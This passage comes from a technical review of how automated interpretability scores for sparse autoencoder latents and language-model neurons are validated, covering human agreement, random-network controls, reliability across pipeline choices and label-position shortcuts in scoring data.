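The questions overlap, but the same latent can score very differently on them. The explainer described one Gemma 2 9B latent as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. Its fuzzing score was 0.90, because the scorer could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb. But its detection score was 0.43, below the 0.5 that guessing would give. Most passages contain a linking verb, and the scorer couldn't tell from the explanation which of those passages activate the latent. Another latent, which responds to web addresses with query parameters, had a fuzzing score of 0.97 but a simulation score of 0.19.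 The scorer could distinguish a marked address from other marked text but could not predict which parts of the address were active.

Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing is therefore the closer substitute for simulation, while detection adds more information beyond what simulation provides.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, define purity as average precision. They have a language model rate each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, discard the passages rated 1, and rank the rest by the latent's activation. Moving down the ranking one passage at a time, let pⱼ be the share of passages so far that express the concept, and let rⱼ be the share of all concept passages found so far. Then

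purity = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

Suppose three of five passages express the concept. If they rank first, second and fourth, the precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is their average, 0.92. If they rank second, third and fifth, purity is 0.59. A latent unrelated to the concept would score roughly the share of passages that express it, so purity scores are comparable only between tests where that share is similar.

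Puri and colleagues also measure clarity, which is high if a language model can use the explanation to write text that activates the latent. One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Passages that activated the latent contained the word "belt", so purity was high, but text written to match "belt" seldom activated it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the same measures to evaluate descriptions of latents written in a structured language instead of free prose.

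Choosing explanations by their simulation scores can favor neurons that also respond strongly to things the explanations don't describe. Puri and colleagues examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose explanations came from a model that other researchers had trained to get high simulation scores. The tenth of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and were worse on purity.

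Even the comparison of whole SAEs can depend on the score. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents had higher scores. Puri and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to 65,000 lowered average clarity from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. They suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts so finely that the explainer can't describe the differences. The studies used different models as well as different scores, so it is unclear why their results conflict.

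Puri and colleagues tested the role claim separately by turning each latent up or down and measuring how much more often the model's output expressed the concept. The 16,000-latent SAE averaged only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### People's ratings of the explanations

To compare the scores with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on 700 passages in total. The raters chose from four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to saying that the explanation described why the marked tokens were active. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two scores that need even less computation had much weaker correlations, of 0.34 and 0.32. One compares embeddings (numerical summaries) of the explanation and the passages, and the other measures how much the explanation helps a language model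 to predict the text.

With only 81 explanations, the differences between 0.69, 0.60 and 0.59 could easily be due to chance. The result still shows that scores from the tasks that need less compute agree with human judgements about as well as simulation scores do, which was the main thing researchers needed to know before replacing simulation. Human-written explanations scored about the same as those from Llama and Claude.

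The ratings measure whether an explanation fits a passage. Someone who rates the explanation "the word 'stop'" against the passage "We won't stop singing now" has no reason to rate it lower for being too broad, because the passage shows only that it fits. These correlations are therefore better evidence that the scores measure recall than that they measure precision.

### Scoring a latent without an explanation

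A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, that the explainer failed to describe it, or that the scorer misunderstood the description. Paulo and Belrose (2025) remove the description from the evaluation in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They also reject the assumption that an interpretable latent's meaning must fit into a sentence. They consider a latent interpretable if a person who has seen some activating examples can recognise others.

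Their main test adapts word intrusion. A person or a language model sees five passages of 32 tokens, four that activate the latent and one intruder that does not, and tries to pick the intruder. Guessing is right 20% of the time. The researchers divide the latent's range of activation into ten equal groups, called deciles, and take all four activating passages from the same decile, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. They mark the active tokens in those four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.

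The marks help with the problem that the invented "until" latent posed for ordinary intrusion, because readers who saw "until" marked in four passages about baking would have a good chance of noticing it. But the marks can also make the task easy for trivial reasons. If a latent is active only on the word "file", anyone can find the passage where other words are marked.

Paulo and Belrose did the human version of the intruder test themselves, on 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest decile. Their accuracy was above 80% on about a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. The table shows the correlation between each automated score and human accuracy across the 56 latents.

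| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the passages' embeddings | 0.48 |

The 0.84 is impressive because the human scores were noisy. Each latent's score was based on about 10 to 20 questions, and with 15 questions an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. However, the comparison favours the first row, because Claude and the people did the same task, while fuzzing and detection also depend on an explanation that the people never saw. The 0.84 shows that Claude can replace a person at finding intruders, but not that intruder detection is the best measure of interpretability.

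Latents usually came out as somewhat less interpretable when Claude and the other models judged them than when people did. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that the models did not rely on patterns too convoluted for people to see. The choice of model still matters, because Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of only 27%, and using it as the judge would have made most of these latents look uninterpretable.

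A variant of the test shows that a latent's meaning can change with the strength of its activation. All five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If the latent only indicated whether one concept was present, the intruder would be impossible to identify. Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time when the other four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest. When the four came from a low decile and the intruder from a high one, the model was right only 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The model probably picked one of the weaker examples because the strong one looked like the clearest case of the theme.

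### High match rates and modest correlations

Researchers who use a language model judge often check it against a few people. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a version of detection in *C2R*, a study of a new way to train SAEs. GPT-5-mini predicted which of 15 new passages would activate each latent. Three annotators read the same activating examples as the explainer, wrote their own explanations for 30 latents and made the same predictions, 450 each. On average their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the scores was only 0.74, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators.

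A match rate is hard to interpret without the base rate, because if hardly any passages activated the latents, two readers who always answered "no" would match almost perfectly. In the prompt that Jin and colleagues print as an example, six of the 15 passages contain "round" or "circular". If 40% of passages activated the latents, two people answering "yes" at random 40% of the time would agree on 52% of passages, and a 97.3% match would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.94. Even if only two passages in 15 activated the latents, kappa would be 0.88, so chance agreement explains little of the result.

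The items are easy, which probably explains more. In the same prompt, the passages without either word are about unrelated things such as Facebook and football coaches, so anyone who knows that the latent responds to round shapes will reject them. Passages about spirals, curves or rings would test the judge on borderline cases, where people and models are more likely to differ.

The correlation is lower because it measures something else. It compares the scores of latents, and a latent's score is the share of its 15 predictions that were right. When a person and the model disagree about a passage, exactly one of them is right, so the disagreement changes the gap between their scores by one passage. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements in 450. Suppose that they fall on 12 different latents, half in each direction. Measured in passages, the difference between the two scores then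 has a variance of 12/30, or 0.4. If the person's scores and the model's scores each have variance V across latents, their correlation is

r = 1 − 0.4 / (2V)

The same match rate would give a correlation of 0.98 if scores typically varied by three passages from latent to latent (V = 9), but only 0.75 if they varied by 0.9 of a passage (V = 0.81). The narrower spread is plausible here because the SAEs that supplied the latents had average scores of about 0.92, or nearly 14 right out of 15. When almost every latent scores 13, 14 or 15, a single disagreement can change their order.

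The match rate supports using GPT-5-mini in place of a person to make individual predictions on passages like these, but the correlation is the relevant measure for ranking latents. With 30 latents, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.87. Jin and colleagues compare types of SAE by their average scores, and four of the five averages lie between 0.912 and 0.924. Agreement with people on 30 latents can't show that differences this small are real.

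### Pass-or-fail verdicts and selected latents

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, present a system that describes what activates a latent, what the latent promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. For example, a latent might respond to words about cats and promote "cute" and "lovely". A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores the proposed connection from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Two researchers rated 40 latents without seeing these scores. One agreed with the system's pass-or-fail result on 38 latents and the other on 37, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the system's scores.

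The counts of 38 and 37 include agreements on failures as well as passes. The two researchers also agreed with each other on 37, with a kappa of 0.826, which implies that chance agreement was about 57%. If chance agreement was the same for the system, its kappas with the two researchers were about 0.88 and 0.83, which is strong agreement even after accounting for base rates.

However, Liu and colleagues had chosen the 40 latents to include low, middle and high scores. Clear failures and clear successes are easier to agree on than borderline cases, and a wide spread of scores raises a correlation. At least 80% of all 250 latents in the study passed. A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged the full set and agreed with DeepSeek on 80.4% of verdicts, with a rank correlation of 0.65. If both models passed 80% of the latents, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.39.

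Surprisingly, two people agreed with the judge more closely than another capable model did. The choice of latents may partly explain this. The two raters also co-wrote the study, so they knew what the team meant by a supported connection. Their agreement is good evidence that DeepSeek applies the team's standard as the team would. To learn whether other people would accept the same connections, the team would need raters who had not helped develop the system.

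A third comparison relies more heavily on exact matches. In *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), human annotators and GPT-4o rated 100 latents from 1 to 5 for how consistent their examples were, and gave the same score to 91 of them. The average score for the team's own SAE was about 4.4, so a judge that gave every latent a 5 could match people fairly often without distinguishing between latents. Zeng and colleagues report no kappa or correlation that would rule this out. They also compare how often people and GPT-4o used each of four categories, such as "semantic concept" (42% and 38%), but similar totals do not show that both put the same latents in each category.

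### Errors that judges and people share

Two readers can agree because both make the same mistake. If a person and a model both labelled the invented "until" latent as "baking", they would agree on all 200 passages of the earlier test but be right about only 90.

Something similar but much milder probably happened in the study by Jin and colleagues. If GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the 30 latents was close to the average of 0.92, it made about 36 wrong predictions out of 450. The average annotator disagreed with it on 12 passages, so the annotator must have made at least 24 of the same errors. If their errors had been independent and equally common, they would have agreed on about 85% of passages. The most likely explanation is that the latents sometimes behaved in ways that nobody could have predicted from the examples in step 2.

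The effect of errors that people and the judge share depends on what the judge produces. In detection, researchers compare the judge's predictions with real activations, so a shared error still lowers the score if the test includes passages that expose it. Human agreement then shows that people could make much the same predictions, so the score does not depend on an ability that only the model has. Human agreement adds little evidence about the latent itself, because the comparison with real activations has already tested that.

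There is no such comparison when the judge rates examples, as GPT-4o did for Zeng and colleagues. The people and the model read the same top-activating examples with the same instructions. Their agreement supports the naming claim, but if the examples are misleading, having a person rate them as well helps little, just as a second annotator helped little with random directions in the BERT study.

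Some errors that language models and human raters share may come from the readers rather than the examples. Puri and colleagues warn that when a latent responds to a concept only in English text, a language model may describe it as representing the concept in general, but would mention the language if the latent responded only to text in another one. An English-speaking rater who sees only English passages could easily leave out the same detail. Both readers could agree on every English passage without finding the mistake, though a French passage about the concept would reveal it.

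## Control experiments on the automated scores

Because a control experiment does not need a judge who is right, it can sometimes reveal mistakes that people and a language model both make, which comparing their judgements cannot do. In one kind of control, the researcher removes what the score is supposed to measure and scores the latents again. If the score stays high, its validity is in doubt. In another kind, the researcher changes something that should make no difference before rescoring, and a large change in the score shows that it is unreliable.

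### Latents from untrained networks

A test of validity comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random numbers for all its weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
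- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input and output
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs

In the control, the word "small" looks different to the network each time it appears, so no latent can respond to it consistently.

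Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents from each SAE and then did the fuzzing task, judging whether marked tokens fitted the explanation. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control did little better than guessing. The random versions of the smaller models had relatively low scores, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. This is consistent with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

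The control is evidence against the possibility that the score is meaningless because the explainer can write something plausible about any set of passages and the scorer will accept it. The control's latents went through the same steps with the same explainer and scorer, so a meaningless score should have been high for them as well.

The other reading is that the latents of a random network really are readable, because text has structure of its own. Suppose that the input x is a combination of a few active concepts z, each with its own direction in a matrix D, plus some noise ε. Multiplying by random weights W gives

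Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The result is still a combination of the same few concepts, with only their directions changed, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks are not this simple, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random two-layer networks also kept their outputs sparse. The outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs had no structure, so a random network may create some of this sparsity itself. The researchers leave open whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in language models.

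The latents they print from the random networks support the second reading. Most respond to a single token, like many that Bricken and colleagues found after shuffling a model's weights. One from a random version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on "small", whether the text is about dogs or a choice of sizes. Another, from the model before training, responds to "trainers" in passages about tennis lessons and in an advertisement for running shoes. Anyone can name these latents and predict when they will be active, so the naming and prediction claims can both be true of a network that has learned nothing. The examples give no sign that the network distinguishes the two meanings of "trainers".

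The fuzzing score is therefore somewhat valid as a measure of readability, but its average has very little validity as a measure of learned computation. If SAEs on random and trained networks are about equally likely to get a high average, then a high average has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that the network learned these patterns.

Heap and colleagues tried a second measure that did separate the two. For each latent, let pₜ be the share of its total activation, across its top-activating examples, that falls on token t. The entropy of these shares is

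H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 for a latent that is active only on "small", and 3 for one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone does not show that a model has learned anything, since the control had the highest values. But only the trained network had latents that combined high entropy with a high fuzzing score, which means that they responded to many different tokens and an explanation still predicted their activity. Such a latent is better evidence of learning than a high average.

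The study covers one family of models, one explainer and one text collection, and the researchers repeated the measurements with different random seeds only for the smallest model. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Another result suggests that the average score misses other things too. On the billion-parameter model, they trained an SAE with far fewer latents than usual and only four active per token instead of 32. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its autointerpretability scores were about the same.

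### Random parts inside the SAE

A researcher can also keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. This is another test of validity, but it asks what the SAE's own training contributes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones, mainly on Gemma 2 2B:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction dᵢ keeps its random starting value.
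- In the frozen encoder, random numbers determine which inputs excite each latent, and training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.

GPT-4o-mini explained 200 latents from each SAE and predicted which of 100 passages would activate each one. The ordinary SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The table also includes two other tests. Probing measures how well the best single latent predicts a labelled property of a text, such as its language. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without affecting the others.

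| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract says that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, which did badly on editing, and the 0.73 is from the soft-frozen decoder, which did badly on probing.

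The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. Call its random start r, and let u be any direction at right angles to r, with both of length 1. Training can then move the latent's direction to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction that the SAE has learned from the data. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of any particular true direction, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to make a latent readable. The encoder, which decides when the latent is active, trains without any restriction. The score of 0.88 therefore shows that an SAE can produce readable latents without learning its directions precisely. It does not show that random latents are as readable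 as learned ones.

The frozen encoder comes closer to testing that, and the result was much weaker, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Annotators, by contrast, saw a pattern in 82% of random directions in BERT. The two studies differ in many ways, but it seems harder for a random direction to pass a prediction test on passages that activate it at varying strengths than to look meaningful in a list of top examples.

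The interpretability scores come from a single run. For the other tests, the researchers trained three copies of each SAE, and the ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Full training therefore helps, but often so little that a good score alone cannot show that the SAE has found the right latents. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

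They use artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions to make a similar point about reconstruction. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Scoring the same latents twice

Even a valid score is of little use for choosing latents if it changes each time a researcher computes it. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested only this, and say plainly that they studied reliability and not validity. They scored about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia 160M and the Swiss model Apertus 8B, by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They then changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

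- the text collection (two general collections, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the draw, a random choice of 10 passages from the latent's 100 most strongly activating ones, repeated five times
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, here computed from repeated scores of the same latents. With σ² for variance, it is

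ICC = σ²(between latents) / [σ²(between latents) + σ²(within a latent)]

In an invented example with three latents, the first column shows the scores from the first draw, and the other columns show two possible results of a second draw.

| Latent | First draw | Second draw, stable | Second draw, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

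With k scores for each latent, the usual estimate of the intraclass correlation is (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W), where B is k times the variance of the latents' averages and W is the average variance of the scores within a latent. In the stable case, B is 0.125 and W is 0.0033, which gives 0.95. In the unstable case, B is 0.005 and W is 0.083, which gives −0.89. Although a true share of variance cannot be negative, the estimate can be when the latents' averages are closer together than noise alone would make them. The average over all three latents is 0.5 every time, so reporting only that average would hide the difference between the two cases.

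By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
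| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation had little effect on any score except fuzzing, but drawing new passages changed every score a great deal. One Pythia latent got the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in three of the five draws. Its simulation scores in those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, so the test passages must have caused the differences.

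A low value for text collections is harder to interpret. A latent that responds to computer code may have a good explanation on a collection of code and a poor one on Wikipedia, and that difference would reflect the latent itself. But the scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text.

The near-zero result for simulation across draws needs some care. The average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. If each latent's passages were chosen independently at random, an average over this many latents should vary by only about 0.02 from draw to draw, and two different models should not follow the same pattern. Something must have shifted all the scores in a draw together, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions from every latent's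 list of passages.

A shift like this lowers the intraclass correlation without changing the order of the latents. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the correlation for simulation to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Those values are still very poor, so the conclusion holds. But it may not apply to standard simulation, because the printed prompt calls for the scorer to give one number per passage instead of one per token.

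Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above guessing, whereas other pipelines get much higher fuzzing scores. If a scorer is close to guessing on every latent, the differences between latents' scores are mostly noise, and repeat measurements will agree poorly. The results are therefore good evidence that this version of fuzzing is unreliable, but weaker evidence about fuzzing in general.

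### Stable averages, unstable rankings

People who want to monitor or steer a model usually look for its best latents, so they care more about how latents rank than about the average score. Van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring latents under each condition and compared the lists. For each pair, they divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on either, then divided that by the value expected by chance to get a ratio called lift. For lists of k latents out of N, the chance value is k/(2N − k), or 0.021 for ten out of 240. Lift is 1 when two lists overlap as much as expected by chance, and about 47 when they are identical.

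The lift for simulation was 28 for Pythia and 44 for Apertus when only the wording changed, but 0.8 and 1.0 with a new draw. Detection on Apertus is the clearest example of average scores staying stable while rankings change. The average score rounded to 0.60 in all five draws, yet a latent in the top ten of one draw was no more likely than any other to be in the top ten of the next.

The small number of test passages probably explains part of this, as in the study by Jin and colleagues. Detection used ten activating and ten inactive passages, so one changed verdict moves a latent's score by 0.05, about the standard deviation of scores across Apertus latents.

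### Pipeline choices against SAE design

Researchers often use these scores to argue that one type of SAE is better than another. To see whether that is safe, van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE designs and estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. They treat a latent's score as an overall average plus a separate random effect for the latent, the text collection, the draw and so on:

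score = μ + latent + collection + draw + explainer + design

The model jointly estimates a separate variance for each effect. The paper also reports a share for wording. According to its appendix, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance in simulation scores for Pythia, the collection for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the SAE design for 2%. The largest share for design was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the collection accounted for 46%. The main text gives somewhat different figures for some shares, but in both versions the pipeline choices together account for more variance than the design for every score and both models.

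The comparison is not quite like for like, because the researchers can follow one latent across collections, but different SAEs have different latents. They can therefore compare designs only by the overall distribution of scores. Someone choosing between SAEs needs to know how much the average scores vary. For simulation on Pythia, the averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three designs, from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four collections, and from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Design therefore mattered about as much as the collection, and both mattered much less than the draw. A difference of 0.1 between two papers' average scores could still come entirely from their choice of text.

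Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for anyone who reports such scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times with one factor changed, preferably the draw because that is cheapest, and computes two numbers. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the lift for the top latents should be at least 2. They also list what a paper should report:

- the text collection, with its size and type of content
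- how many activating examples the explainer saw, and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

Measuring how similar the explanations are cannot replace the check, because explanations stayed similar even when scores did not. The threshold for lift is lenient, since two lists of ten out of 240 that share only one latent have a lift of 2.5. The list also omits the scorer, which the team kept fixed and which can affect scores too.

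A researcher whose scores fail the check can average them over more draws. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five draws would raise the reliability of detection on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.5, and reaching 0.8 would take about 19 draws. Averaging reduces only random variation, so it would not correct a flaw that every draw shares.

### Rules that never see the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines one such flaw, which affects validity. It finds that the way pipelines build their test items is often enough to reveal the answer.

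The main data come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with their explanations and scores. Chen took 500 random latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs. A run typically has 20 passages that activate the latent and five that do not, with some tokens marked in each passage. The software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the point of highest activation. In 91.3% of cases that point is the ninth token, the middle one, and the software marks it along with any other strongly active tokens. The inactive passages have no activations to mark, so the software picks positions with a random number generator. It restarts the generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places, which almost never include the middle.

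A rule can therefore give the answer "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark, without using the text or the explanation. Chen measured the rule's success by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on activating and inactive passages, so always answering "yes" would score only 0.5. The rule scored 0.979, while the language models given the explanations scored 0.838. A second rule, based only on the number of marks, scored 0.969. Inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marks and activating ones had 1.9.

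Other tests have the same weakness in different forms. For twelve latents from a Gemma 2 model on the same site, the passages are longer and the peak can be anywhere, and the middle-token rule scored only 0.552. A rule that counts marks scored 0.981 on these latents, compared with 0.794 for the language models. EleutherAI's current software always marks one particular position in inactive passages, and a rule that checks this position scored 0.978.

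OpenAI's simulation data have no marks, but the order of the passages is a cue, because the files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity on every token of those five and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages. The result shows that knowing only which passages are active can give a higher correlation than GPT-4's predictions for individual tokens.

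### Whether the scorers used the shortcut

Chen's evidence suggests that the language models mostly did not use the shortcut in the data. For the first 50 latents on the site, each of three scorers judged 16 passages where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. In 11 of these, the latent was active but the middle token was unmarked, and the scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10. In the other five, the latent was inactive but the middle token was marked, and all three scorers correctly rejected every one. Sixteen passages are too few to rule out a small effect. It is also unclear whether the scorers used the number of marks, because they tended to do better on latents where counting marks works well.

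The middle-token rule's score of 0.979 depends on reconstructed positions for the marks. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen worked out the positions from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks in inactive passages were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880. That is still above the language models' 0.838, but the rule would beat them in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The result for counting marks does not depend on their positions.

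The untrained networks offer some independent evidence. Heap and colleagues used EleutherAI's software, possibly an earlier version, for their fuzzing task. If their scorer had relied on where the marks were, it should also have done well on the noise control, because those passages would have carried the same cue, but it did little better than guessing. The shortcut is therefore unlikely to explain the untrained networks' high scores. The researchers also found a similar pattern with detection, which uses no marks.

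A scorer trained on such data is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the stored passages, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on latents that were not in its training data. The same model trained without explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of that.

### Natural passages and shuffled explanations

To remove the cue from position, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text, with the peak activation at a random place in each. The set covers 49 latents, usually with five activating and five random passages for each. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Chen then shuffled the explanations among the latents so that Jev received the wrong ones.

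| Prediction on the natural passages | Average correlation with real activations |
|---|---|
| Jev with the true explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev with a shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Best single position, chosen afterwards | 0.015 |

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same contrast at a lower level, with 0.194 for true explanations and 0.019 for shuffled ones. Both models were clearly using the content of the explanations.

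Jev's score of 0.331 is much better evidence about the explanations than the 0.478 it had scored for the same latents on Neuronpedia's stored passages. A rule that predicts activity only on the middle token scored 0.72 on those stored passages, while no method that ignores the explanations comes close to 0.331 on the others.

Chen also tested whether the shortcut changed which latents look best, and found no proof that it did. Jev's scores on the stored and natural passages had a rank correlation of 0.732, higher than the correlation between the stored scores and those of the middle-token rule. But the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. On artificial rankings that mixed the shortcut with the natural scores, it detected a problem only once the shortcut made up about 60% of the mixture.

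Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats a baseline, the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and falls to that baseline or lower when the explanation is replaced with a shuffled one. Both comparisons must use the same test items as the original score. The middle-token rule scored 0.979 on one set of latents and 0.552 on another, so a researcher cannot take the baseline from an earlier paper or assume it is 0.5.

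Better items would lower the null score in the first place. Suppose that a rule says "yes" to some set A of mark patterns. If P₊(A) and P₋(A) are the shares of activating and inactive passages with those patterns, the rule's balanced accuracy is

½ [1 + P₊(A) − P₋(A)]

If the marks in inactive passages are placed at positions copied from randomly chosen activating ones, the two shares are equal on average for every A, and no rule about marks can be expected to beat 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test items that use it.

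A shuffled explanation is the right null control for testing whether an explanation predicts a latent's activity, but it doesn't test whether the network learned anything. The latent that responds to "small" in a random Pythia model would probably pass Chen's test, since "the word 'small'" predicts its activity far better than an explanation borrowed from another latent would. To claim that training produced a latent, a researcher also needs scores from a randomised copy of the network, obtained with the same explainer, scorer and method of building the test items.

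## A disputed audit of neurons in language models

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues scored GPT-4's explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable, even by the team's most generous measure. By then he had re-examined a random sample of 500 of these neurons with newer AI tools and, according to Hindustan Times, estimated that about 70% had just one main meaning. His estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much more recent model from Alibaba, was roughly 90%.

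### Three counts under different rules

| | Score, 2023 | Rereading, 2026 | Audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Tools | GPT-4 as explainer and scorer | Newer AI tools | Newer AI tools |
| What a unit needs in order to count | An explanation with a simulation score above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
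| Share that counts | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the gap between 1.7% and 70% must come from the measurement. Sampling error explains almost none of the gap, since the 95% confidence interval around 70% for a sample of 500 neurons is about 66% to 74%. The blogger thezvi, who reviews the essay generally favourably in *I Can See Everything*, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

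A simulation score above 0.7 is a demanding standard because the predictions have to account for about half of the variance in the real activations. The example latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" scored 0.62 over ten tokens, so it would not meet the standard, though most readers would say it has one main function. The latent for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.19 and would fall far short.

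The 2023 figure also counts a neuron as unexplained whenever GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation of it, even if a better one exists. But 1.7% is not a safe minimum, because Huang and colleagues took their 300 neurons from those with high scores, and the explanations still matched the neurons' behaviour poorly.

A count of neurons with one main meaning is closer to the naming claim, so both figures for GPT-2 XL could be correct. A careful reader may be able to name a neuron's theme even if a short description of that theme predicts the neuron's activation badly from token to token.

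### Poles and offshoots

The figure for Qwen3-32B has a different denominator. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, and many recent models, Qwen's among them, have neurons that can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. If x is the input to the layer, such a neuron computes

a(x) = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

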